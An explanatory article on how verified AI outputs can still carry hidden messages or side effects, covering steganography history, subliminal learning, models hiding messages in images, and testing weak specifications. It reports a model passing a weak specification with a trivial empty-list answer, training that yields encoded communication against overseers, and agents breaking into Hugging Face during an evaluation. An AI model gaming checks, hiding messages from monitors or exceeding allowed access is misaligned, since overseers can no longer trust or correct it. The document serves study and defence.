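# AI Outputs That Pass Every Check but Carry Hidden Messages or Side Effects

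## What a check covers and what it can miss

Verifying an AI system's output means comparing it, whether it is a program, a proof or a plan, with a stated requirement and accepting it only if it passes. People rely on checks such as test suites and proof checkers because they often cannot follow the full output themselves. But a pass establishes only the property that the check tests for. An output can have that property and still carry a hidden message, or do something on the user's machine that the requirement doesn't cover.

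Security researchers met this problem in the 1970s while working on nuclear sensors and on operating systems for classified data. It matters for AI because language models now produce work that passes strict checks. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked off-the-shelf models to write programs with machine-checkable proofs of correctness in three languages. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

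### A sorting routine and its proof

For example, suppose a user asks an AI system to write a routine that sorts a list of numbers and removes duplicates, and to prove that the routine works. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, the routine should return 1, 2, 3. The AI system's output is the file it delivers, which contains the routine's source text and a formal proof. The list that the routine returns when someone runs it is separate from that output.

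The specification is the written statement, formal or not, of what an output must satisfy. A formal one, as Bursuc and colleagues define it, contains the function's signature (its name, and the types of its input and output) and the conditions that the function must meet. Two conditions are enough here. For every input list *xs*, the returned list *ys* must satisfy:

1. *ys* is strictly increasing, that is, *ys*[i] < *ys*[j] whenever i < j;
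2. a number occurs in *ys* if and only if it occurs in *xs*.

The strict inequality rules out duplicates, and condition 2 prevents the routine from dropping numbers or adding new ones. Together they completely determine the returned list, because a finite set of numbers has only one strictly increasing order.

The check is the procedure that accepts or rejects an output against the specification. A test suite could run the routine on, say, a hundred lists and compare the answers. A proof checker goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows, so acceptance covers every possible list. The difference matters when a capable model writes the output. Bursuc and colleagues kept unit tests away from their models because a model that sees the tests can easily design a program that passes all of them. They also had to screen for ways to switch off the proof checker, such as Lean's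 keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof.

The accepted set is all the outputs that the check would accept for a given task. For the sorting routine this set is infinite, even though only one returned list is correct for each input. It contains merge sorts and insertion sorts (two standard methods that give the same answer by different steps), programs with variables named `left` and `right` and the same programs with `a` and `b`, and both short and roundabout proofs. When the checker accepts the file, the user learns that the file belongs to this set, but not why the system delivered this member rather than another.

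### Three ways to pass

Suppose the specification left out condition 2. A routine that returns the empty list for every input would then pass, with a very short proof that an empty list has no two elements out of order. Such a specification is weak, meaning that it accepts outputs its author did not intend to accept, and a model can exploit it without deception. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample by hand, five successful solutions for each language and data source, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak. Where a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, and the paper describes them as doing so correctly. That description seems right, because the mistake was in the task statement, not in the model's solution or the checker.

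If condition 2 holds again, every member of the accepted set sorts and deduplicates as intended. A system could still deliver a merge sort to mean 0 and an insertion sort to mean 1, and anyone who knew the convention could read one bit from a correct file. The spacing between words in an ordinary office memo can also carry a message without making the memo any worse. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) reports that Margaret Thatcher, annoyed by leaks from her cabinet in the 1980s, apparently had ministers' word processors programmed to encode each machine's identity in that spacing.

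When a specification is weak, someone can in principle point to a bad output that it accepts, such as a routine that always returns the empty list. A hidden message may be present even when every accepted output is good, because the sender encodes it in the rule for choosing among good outputs. Inspecting a single output does not reveal that rule. Adding conditions that each output must meet helps only to the extent that it leaves the sender fewer outputs to choose from.

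The remaining possibility is a side effect, a change in the world, the machine or the reader that the specification does not mention. Both conditions on the sorting routine concern only the returned list, so they do not cover how long the routine runs, how much memory it takes, or whether it leaves a copy of the list in a temporary file. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a similar omission. He had just proved that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of formal rules meant to keep information from flowing out of highly classified processes into less classified ones. Then the kernel's designer explained in a meeting that a high-level process could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota, which the low-level process could detect. The proof was not at fault, because the model did not include the disk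 quota.

An output can also have a side effect on the person who reads it. In his 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano imagines asking a hostile and very intelligent system for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The proof might be valid and still contain an encoded threat that tricks the reader into giving the system more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. These are thought experiments, and Christiano reports no such case. A commenter on the post described the danger as correct information with all its "degrees of freedom besides correctness" used against the recipient.

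The three problems overlap. A harmful side effect also makes the specification weak in a broad sense, because an author who never thought about temporary files would still object to one. Millen's disk quota was a side effect that carried messages. The distinction still matters because each problem needs a different repair. An author can find the missing condition 2 by asking what they wanted from the returned list. To catch the temporary file, they have to think about things unrelated to the list. To stop a hidden message, they have to control how the output is chosen, because each option is acceptable on its own.

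### The prisoners' problem

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking content so that its presence goes unnoticed. People often confuse it with cryptography, which conceals a message's content rather than its existence. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* gives the example of ten Russian spies whom the FBI arrested in 2010. They had encoded their communications in the pixels of innocuous pictures on public websites. Anyone could download the pictures, but only a recipient who knew which digits to read could extract the messages.

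The scientific study of the subject goes back to 1983, when Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through letters carried by the warden's agents, and the warden allows a letter only if he can read all of it and it looks harmless. He permits letters because he hopes to fool a prisoner with a forged one. The prisoners expect this, so they insist on a mark of authenticity that the warden can inspect but cannot imitate. Their letters meet both sides' conditions, with the escape plan hidden in the mark.

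The insistence on authenticity in the story about prison letters comes from arms control. Anderson and Petitcolas call the prisoners a ruse that Simmons used to draw academic attention to questions from then-classified work on verifying nuclear treaties. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) places the origin in 1978, when the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

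Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering gives the details of the plan in its chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*. Giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have had to destroy every silo. In each silo, a Soviet sensor would detect whether a missile was present, sign that single bit, and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. Without the signature, the Americans could have reported full silos as empty. The Americans also had to be sure that nothing except the one bit got out, because ten more bits, which can distinguish 1,024 cases, would have been enough to identify any of the silos.

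Those ten bits could go in the signature. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the method with a single hidden bit. The party whose territory the message crosses, which he calls the host, holds a decryption key *d*. The host can decrypt each message and see that it is exactly the report both sides agreed on, but it cannot forge a report because it cannot encrypt one. The sender has two encryption keys, *e*₁ and *e*₂, though the host believes there is only one. The cipher is designed so that a report encrypted with either key decrypts under *d* to the same text. The sender uses *e*₁ for a 0 and *e*₂ for a 1. The receiver decrypts the report, encrypts it again with each key, and sees which version arrived. The host concludes that nothing is hidden in the message, which Simmons says is technically true.

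In this first design, hiding bits weakens authentication, which relies on redundancy. In Simmons's illustration, a genuine report consists of 48 bits of information followed by 16 zeros, so a cipher chosen at random passes as genuine with a probability of about 1 in 65,000. Each hidden bit uses up one bit of that protection. Ten hidden bits would leave six, and a random forgery would then succeed one time in 64. But other cryptographers had just proposed digital signature schemes with as many spare bits as there were bits in the open message, and a sender could fill these without weakening the signature at all.

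Parts of the historical account are shaky. Klaus Schmeh, writing for ScienceBlogs (2018), notes that Simmons wrote the story down about twenty years after the event, from old notes he no longer fully understood. One of Schmeh's readers suspects that Simmons confused the Minuteman with another missile, the MX. Schmeh also says that the National Security Agency, which had helped develop the protocol, thought the method was sound in theory but easy to prevent in practice, and that the plan was eventually dropped over its cost. None of this affects the mathematics, which anyone can work through in the 1985 paper.

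Anyone who accepts a file because a checker accepts it is in the same position as the host. The host decrypts each cipher and compares the result with the report, but two different ciphers pass this check for every report. The receiver can tell which of the two was sent, so the choice between them can carry a hidden message that the check misses. Someone proving the sorting routine correct can choose from far more than two proofs that the checker would accept equally.

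### On purpose, through training, by accident

The sensor in the silo would have carried hidden bits because somebody designed it to. In AI systems, such design is only one possible cause. If the hiding is deliberate, it could be the work of a person who trained or instructed the system, or of the system itself if it pursues its own aims.

Training can also produce hidden content that nobody planned. Suppose developers reward a system whenever a second model reads its program and then does well on a related task. Wording that helps the second model will become more common, whether or not any human can see why it helps. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which hidden communication arose in roughly this way, from training against an overseer. The paper also points out that training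 leaves behind harmless oddities, and that it is unclear whether the strange word choices in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model are benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

Some content is accidental. The first letters of five variable names may spell a word. The running time of a common sorting method such as quicksort depends on the data it sorts, although no one intended it to.

Whether a side effect is deliberate or accidental makes little difference, because a running time that reveals something about a confidential list does so regardless of the cause. Intent matters more for a hidden message, which needs a receiver who can decode it. Nobody learns anything from a word that appears by chance if no one is looking for it. Intent also affects how long a countermeasure works. Somebody who hides things on purpose will respond to a new check by moving to something it doesn't examine,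 while an accidental problem won't change in response.

All of this becomes harder to notice as the system becomes more capable. Anderson and Petitcolas observe that someone who does a little more work than a normal user will find some room to hide data, and that a warden who does still more work may remove that room. Detection therefore depends on the difference in ability between the writer and the checker. A clumsy sender who hides a message deliberately has to use peculiar names or pointless steps, but a skilled one can generate many acceptable files and deliver one that carries the message and looks like an ordinary programmer's work. A more skilled system can also find subtler gaps in a specification. A weak system's routine returns the empty list, which the first user will notice, but a strong system could write one that fails only on lists nobody is likely to try.

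When hidden content comes from training, a capable second model may pick up regularities that a human reader takes for style or does not see at all. Accidents become harder to recognise because the reader has to know what normal looks like. Anwar and colleagues stress that normal reasoning already varies a great deal between models and training procedures, so a baseline taken from one model may not fit another. A superfluous step stands out in a student's program, but when a system that programs better than the reader writes an unfamiliar algorithm, the reader may mistake such a step for a clever one, or just as easily become suspicious of a step that is clever.

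If the checker also uses AI systems, the difference in ability need not grow. But the user then has to trust the second system, and cannot fully assess its verdict either.

### What the word "verified" leaves out

A colleague who is told that the sorting routine is verified still has to find out what was checked. "Verified" could mean that the returned list was shown to meet both conditions for all inputs, that the routine was tested on a hundred cases, or that the output was checked for being sorted but not for condition 2.

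The colleague also needs to know what the check did not constrain. Here that includes the sorting method, the names, the comments and the structure of the proof, as well as the running time, the memory use and any files the routine touches.

Whether a file is harmless also depends on who receives it. The receiver of a hidden message is anyone or anything that can read it or act on it: a person, another model, a program, or a later training run that takes the file in as data. Anwar and colleagues centre their analysis on the receiver because people and systems hide messages to achieve something, so a message's value must eventually appear in what the receiver does. If the file goes only to a compiler and then to an isolated machine, the variable names normally disappear on the way and can't inform anyone, but the running time still matters for any other program on that machine. If the engineer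 also posts the file to a public code repository, the names, the comments and the proof all reach readers the engineer doesn't know, including any models later trained on that repository.

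## Evidence that AI outputs can carry hidden information

A model that later trains on a repository containing the sorting routine may learn more than how to sort. The evidence for this comes from two kinds of experiment. In experiments on instructed hiding, researchers told a model to hide a message, which showed what it could do. In experiments on spontaneous hiding, hidden content arose without anyone asking for it, though "spontaneous" does not imply that the model intended it. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between hiding on request and hiding in situations that make it likely without a prompt. Someone deciding whether to use a file can infer little from a model's success on request about how often it hides things on its own.

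### An image translator that stored what the map left out

CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn one kind of image into another without seeing matched pairs, is a well-known example of spontaneous hiding. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One translator, *F*, turned photographs into maps, and another, *G*, turned maps into photographs. They were trained to produce images that two other networks would classify as real, and to recover each photograph *x* from its map, so that *G*(*F*(*x*)) was close to *x*.

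The designers of the second goal hoped the map would record what the photograph showed, such as a street or a park. But a map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of most trees, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. A translator that drew only what a map normally shows could not have met the goal. Yet when Chu and colleagues gave the system photographs it had not seen in training, the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. One reconstruction perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked solid grey in the intermediate map.

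The first translator had stored the missing detail in variations too faint for people to see. To confirm this, the researchers added noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. The second translator was therefore recovering the dots from the faint variations, not inferring them from the visible streets. The researchers could also make it produce any photograph they chose by imperceptibly altering almost any map.

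Both translators learned at the same time, and the second became more sensitive to these faint alterations as training went on. Chu and colleagues write that the model learns to "cheat", but this can be explained without assuming intention. Training rewarded a faithful reconstruction and did not penalise invisible storage, so among maps that look the same to a person, it favoured those that also encoded the photograph.

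CycleGAN shows that a network can learn to hide information without anyone planning it when training rewards a receiver for recovering what the visible output omits. But CycleGAN is a small image network, so the result isn't evidence of how often language models do something similar. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel for the additional information, to reduce the training pressure to hide it, but left testing this to future work.

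### Number lists that pass on a preference

With CycleGAN, the receiver was part of the same training process, but information can also reach a separate model that trains on the output later. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The paper concerns distillation, a common technique in which developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

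In the best-known experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write number sequences, and then trained a student model on them. According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without that training. The word "owl" never appeared in the training data.

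Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure, and their filter discarded every completion that had the wrong format or contained anything besides three-digit numbers and separators. Cloud's team also trained teachers to behave badly and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, from their output. MeteoWeb reports that the students still picked up harmful tendencies, including calls for violence. The headline of Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, quotes one such answer.

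Every list the student received had passed the filter, and the preference shows only in which numbers appear, and how often, across thousands of lists. Nief and colleagues trained their students on 10,000 examples, so their result doesn't show that a single sorting routine could change a later model in the same way. But the effect also occurs with program code, and a company that trained its next model on thousands of routines from its current one would be much closer to the conditions of the experiment.

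The effect appears mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same base model. Training an unrelated model on the lists will probably not produce it. But developers often build several models from one base, so this condition is easy to meet inside a single company.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that explains part of this dependence. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights θ₀ (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount *t*. On a given input, the teacher's output now differs from the original model's by approximately *Jt*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The student, still at θ₀, takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If squared error measures the distance, that step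 is

*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jt*,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

*t* · *s* = η‖*Jt*‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. It moves partly in the same direction unless that change makes no difference to the outputs on which the student trains. Suppose the teacher acquired *t* in one small training step that increased its preference for owls. To a first approximation, the student's step then either increases the student's preference for owls too or leaves it unchanged, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. If the two models start from different weights, their derivatives no longer match and the guarantee no longer holds.

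The proof covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the owl experiment the researchers changed only the teacher's instructions. Although the theorem makes the result less mysterious, the main experiment needs further explanation.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a student model can pick up a preference from numbers its teacher generated. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations, the values that its layers compute as it processes text. The researchers averaged this shift over many prompts to get a single direction, and found that students trained on the teacher's numbers shifted in much the same direction. Students hardly picked up the preference when the researchers removed the direction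 from the teacher but left the instruction in place. They did pick it up when the researchers dropped the instruction and added the direction to the teacher directly. Undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed over half of the behaviour, so one direction accounts for most of the effect, though apparently not all of it.

This account, unlike a simpler one, predicts that if adding the direction for an animal doesn't change what a model says, numbers from a teacher that prefers that animal won't teach the preference either. Blank and colleagues found this pattern when they tested 16 animals on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the direction nor the numbers had an effect. The account also suggests why the effect rarely transfers between models, since each represents the same concept differently. A direction from OLMo, another open model, made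 OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues are more sceptical of the effect's importance. Most of the experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can use. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for wolves rose from a baseline of 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with ordinary training, which updates all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. When the researchers trained the student with Qwen's default instructions but tested it without them, the preference dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%.

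The two groups' findings are closer than their papers' titles suggest, because Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only under low-rank training. The groups disagree more about what to call it. One calls it a fragile artifact, while the other calls it a special case of something general, since students in their experiments picked up even random directions that had no visible effect on behaviour. Neither view settles what happened with GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, as Nief and colleagues point out, and outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the original result came from low-rank training.

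Data can carry hidden information even when the student model trained on them does not change. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested four open models and found that both Llama 3 students changed very little. The paper's method still approximately recovered the teacher's secret instruction from the numbers, including numbers that had not affected the student. A test with one student therefore cannot rule out that another model or method could recover hidden information from published AI outputs.

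*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that paraphrasing the responses or shuffling the numbers within them also destroys the signal, which makes rewriting an obvious defence to consider. The paper proposes that the teacher behaves much like a random network when it writes the numbers, so its preferences leave traces that have no meaning outside that network. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that as small models went through their initial training, the teacher's choice of first number became less varied while the transfer of a preference for dogs grew stronger. The two trends may have a common cause, but researchers can at least measure how varied the first numbers are.

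Hidden influence may not require a teacher model. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed which animal a model named as its favourite by choosing which numbers to exclude from what it learned from lists of uniformly random numbers. The useful numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model that differed only in random starting values or the order of the data. Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works. If the result holds up, the numbers themselves contained nothing to detect, and all of the influence came from the selection.

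### Messages that models hide on request

The students in those experiments received no explicit messages, but a study from October 2026 tested whether models could pass complete messages to each other inside pictures. Bryan Chan and three colleagues at the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship published it on the forum LessWrong. Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026) reports that the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fifty short texts in 15 languages and told it to hide each one in an ordinary-looking image. They did not specify a method.

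A second session of Fable then received a screenshot of each image, without the original text or the code that drew the image, and recovered 39 of the 50 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 from the same images, and Fable recovered 42 of 50 messages that Astra had hidden. With so few images, the gap between 39 and 44 is weak evidence that Astra reads better than Fable. More importantly, all three rates are high even though the sender and the reader had agreed on nothing beforehand and, in two of the three tests, were made by competing companies.

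These conditions were favourable because the senders were instructed to hide something and the readers knew that a message might be present. According to the French technology site Clubic, the prompt asked the reader whether the image contained a message and told it not to assume anything. Outside the experiment, one internet user had to ask very leading questions before Fable and Astra noticed the message in one of the pictures. The recovery rates also leave out false alarms, which matter to a reviewer because most pictures contain no message.

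In Simmons's design for the missile silos, the sensor and Moscow had to share keys in advance. Fable and Astra communicated without shared keys, which makes hidden communication easier to start but harder to keep private. If a fresh session of the same model can work out the message from a screenshot, so can a reviewer who has that model and thinks to ask it. The Austrian newspaper Heute reports that neither model invented a completely new method, which may partly explain why they could read each other's messages. Chan and colleagues do not claim that there is an immediate danger. They say the decoding is obvious to anyone who watches the commands a model issues while it works, though they had trouble spotting the encoded messages.

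A larger experiment with text shows that recovery rates can mislead. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 responses from three smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model received an everyday task, a private message and a rule for hiding the message in its answer. The models then tried to decode their own responses. The researchers also ran a fixed program that tried to reconstruct each message, and in 168 cases it found a message that the model had missed.

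The program also reconstructed messages from 706 responses in forms that the instructions had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these, Claude 23 and GPT 8. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the same procedures found nothing in 1,500 responses that the researchers paired with unrelated messages. People told the models to hide the messages, but the models supplied some of the details of how to do it. Tailor and colleagues added these procedures after looking at the responses, and they describe the findings as exploratory. They also caution that reconstructing a message does not prove that the model meant to encode it that way.

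Models differed even more in reading hidden messages than in writing them. Given the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude 1. For texts like these, Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap, the difference in how much a message helps an agent that can decode it and one that cannot, would be large. But Claude did poorly partly because it didn't know what to look for. On a separate set of 72 texts, instructions on how to extract the message raised its score from 5 to 57. If a model without such instructions finds nothing hidden in a file, that is therefore weak evidence that an informed reader would find nothing.

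A successful recovery can also be partly a guess. When the researchers changed a single letter of the hidden message, Gemini returned the old message in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in 4. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49. Gemini clearly extracted some information from the hidden message, but it seems to have filled in or corrected individual letters based on what text was likely. Recoveries in the image study may also be partly guesses, since many of its messages were ordinary phrases.

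### Watermarks

Developers also put hidden signals into outputs for legitimate reasons. A watermark is a pattern that people do not normally notice but a suitable detector can recognise. It can show, for example, that an AI system generated a picture. Software can watermark text by slightly favouring some acceptable words over others, which relies on the same freedom of word choice that hiding a harmful message would. The word spacing that reportedly identified British ministers' machines was an early watermark.

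As adopted in 2024, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format from August 2, 2026, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The mark does not have to be hidden, and the Act's preamble lists other techniques alongside watermarks, including metadata (descriptive information attached to a file). Someone who finds an unexplained regularity in a file should therefore ask the provider about watermarking before concluding that the system has concealed something. The user can then test the provider's explanation, because a mark that only identifies the source should not vary with the confidential data in the user's request.

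### Hiding that serves a model's own aims

None of these experiments shows that deployed models hide messages unprompted to serve aims of their own. CycleGAN had no aims beyond its training goals. The owl-loving teacher followed its instructions, and nothing suggests that it was trying to influence a student. Fable and Astra hid messages because researchers told them to. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments that come closer, in which training against an overseer led to hidden communication, but there too the pressure to hide came from the researchers' training.

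In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Clubic, citing OpenAI's technical report, says one agent converted a server's reply into an image and then decoded the image to get credentials for online storage. This was not a steganography experiment, so models have put data into images even when no study asked them to. But the agent used the image to get something it needed for the attack. Separate evidence would be needed to show that it chose an image to escape human notice or had purposes beyond the evaluation.

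The absence of a clear case is only mildly reassuring, because people have not searched most AI outputs for messages, and even models that receive a text with a hidden message often miss it. Still, these results concern what models can do, so they give no basis for estimating how many ordinary files contain anything hidden. They do suggest that if someone instructed the system to put a short message in the sorting routine's file, a current model might well manage it, and the proof checker would accept the result.

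## Testing whether the specification says what was meant

Problem LC0033 in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues was meant to require a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers and removes duplicates. A model submitted a routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list, with a proof that it met the specification, and Lean accepted both.

### How the empty list passes

Call the input list *l* and the returned list *r*. The specification in LC0033 has two conditions:

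- A. For every integer *x*, *x* occurs in *r* if and only if *x* occurs in *l* and *r* contains *x* exactly once.
- B. *r* is in ascending order.

Condition A looks right on a quick reading, since it mentions both lists and seems to forbid repeats. Now let *r* be the empty list and take any integer *x*:

1. The left side, "*x* occurs in *r*", is false, because nothing occurs in an empty list.
2. The right side joins two claims with "and". The second claim is that *r* contains *x* exactly once. The count of *x* in an empty list is zero, so this claim is false, and the whole right side is false whether or not *x* occurs in *l*.
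3. An "if and only if" between two false statements is true. Since *x* could be any integer, condition A holds.
4. No two elements of an empty list are out of order, so condition B holds too.

By the same reasoning, condition A is satisfied whenever *x* is missing from *r*, whatever *l* contains, because the count of *x* in *r* is then zero. The condition therefore restricts only the numbers that appear in *r*, each of which must come from *l* and appear once. It does not require numbers in *l* to appear in *r*. For the input 3, 1, 3, 2, which has three distinct numbers, the specification accepts 2³ = 8 different lists, although its author wanted only one of them. Splitting the condition in two repairs it: *x* occurs in *r* if and only if it occurs in *l*, and no number occurs in *r* more than once.

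Lean could not have caught this, because a verifier checks whether a program meets its specification, not whether the specification says what its author meant. The file for LC0033 contains an example of the right behaviour, a list of numbers beside its sorted version without duplicates, but the example is in a comment, which Lean ignores. Software engineers have long distinguished these two questions. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites Barry Boehm's 1984 distinction between verification, building the product right, and validation, building the right product. Its test set includes 182 pairs in which a Dafny specification does not match the requirement, and the verifier accepts the program in every one.

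Bursuc and colleagues inspected only the specifications of tasks that a model had solved. They judged 9% too weak and found that another 15% were poor translations from a different source or language. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among solved tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. But users receive only solved tasks, so the rate among solved tasks is the relevant one for them.

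### Trying wrong answers and wrong programs

The easiest test of a specification is to check whether it accepts a program that plainly should fail. Before requesting the real routine, the user can try one that returns the empty list, or one that returns its input unchanged. Amster and colleagues describe an earlier system, AlphaVerus, that automates this test by trying to write a trivial program that satisfies each specification. When it succeeds, anyone can see that the specification is weak without understanding the proof.

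A person can also test single answers without writing a program. The table below shows this for the input 3, 1, 3, 2, whose correct answer is 1, 2, 3. "Increasing only" is the sorting specification without its second condition, and "Full" has both conditions.

| Wrong answer | Fault | Increasing only | LC0033 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | everything missing | accepts | accepts | rejects |
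| 1, 3 | 2 missing | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 invented | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | duplicate kept | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 2, 1 | wrong order | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The choice of wrong answers matters more than their number. Testing LC0033 with only the last three answers would have made its specification look sound.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, turned this test into a score. They run an existing program on several inputs, record the outputs, and have a language model propose plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. The score is the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects. In one example, a method should return the largest number in an array, and a specification requires a non-empty array and a result at least as large as every element. For the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it rejects 3 but accepts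 14 and 100, because it doesn't require the result to be in the array.

The specification also accepts the fourth wrong answer in that example, 99 for an empty array, but for a different reason. An empty array breaks the specification's precondition (a condition on the input). A specification with a precondition constrains the output only when the input meets that condition, so any output passes when the input doesn't. This means a specification can be weak because it assumes too much. If the sorting specification assumed that the list had no duplicates, the routine would never have to remove any. If no input could meet the precondition, every program would pass.

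Such tests are cheap to build. Huang and colleagues spent about $250 on model use to produce 58,256 wrong answers for 5,002 programs. They then used the score to train small models to write specifications. On programs from a harder collection, a 7-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected an average of 18.2% of wrong answers before this training and 24.3% after it. Specifications from OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1 rejected 19.6%. These low figures suggest that writing a tight specification for existing code is harder for models than the tidy examples make it look.

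Testers can also damage the program instead of its output. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. For each one, they required the original buggy code to fail verification. They then changed one operator at a time in the corrected code and required most of these altered versions to fail too. In a sorting routine, for example, changing the "less than" that drops duplicates to "less than or equal to" could let duplicates survive. An altered program that still passes is worth examining, although some alterations don't change what a program does.

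### When the reference is weak too

If a trusted specification already exists, a prover can try to show that a new one is equivalent to it. The comparison can be exact because both are formal objects, but the trusted specification may itself be wrong. LC0033 came from CLEVER, an earlier benchmark that grades models by asking them to prove their specifications equivalent to a hidden reference. A correct specification of sorting without duplicates is not equivalent to the one in LC0033, so comparing the two would count against the correct one.

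Huang and colleagues give a second example. Their method `findItem` searches a list for a name and reports whether it found it. The reference specification requires a matching item to exist if the method reports success, but requires nothing if it reports failure, so a method that always reports failure would pass. The reference rejected two of eight wrong answers. A model trained to write specifications at least as strong as the reference added that the method must report success if the first item matches. This was enough for full marks, but its specification still accepted three of the eight wrong answers. The model trained on wrong answers wrote a specification that requires success exactly when a match exists anywhere in the list, which rejected all eight.

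Huang and colleagues treat whatever the existing program returns as correct, so their score measures only how tightly a specification describes that program. For example, their method for finding the largest number in an array returns −1 when the array is empty. If its author had wanted an error message instead, a specification with a perfect score would describe the wrong behaviour.

### Specifications that reject correct work

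A specification must accept correct answers as well as reject wrong ones, because one that rejected everything would catch every wrong answer and still be useless. Huang and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they stopped requiring the existing program to satisfy the new specification. The specifications rejected a larger share of wrong answers, but fewer specifications fitted the program they were supposed to describe.

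A misplaced bracket in condition A is enough to make the specification reject every correct routine. Suppose the author had written that, for every integer *x*, two things hold: *x* occurs in *r* if and only if it occurs in *l*, and *r* contains *x* exactly once. The returned list would then have to contain every integer. A user would notice that quickly, but a specification that rejects correct work only on unusual inputs is harder to catch. When a good program fails, whoever needs a pass may be tempted to loosen the specification until something passes.

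Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested for both faults at once. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked models to turn each English problem statement into two formal conditions, one on inputs and one on outputs. They compiled the conditions into code that they could run on concrete cases. To pass, a specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

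Most of the cases meant to be rejected came from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that competitors design to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. If the program gives a wrong answer, that answer is a real mistake that the official tests missed. Such cases are more demanding than random errors, and the people who wrote the inputs weren't thinking about specifications.

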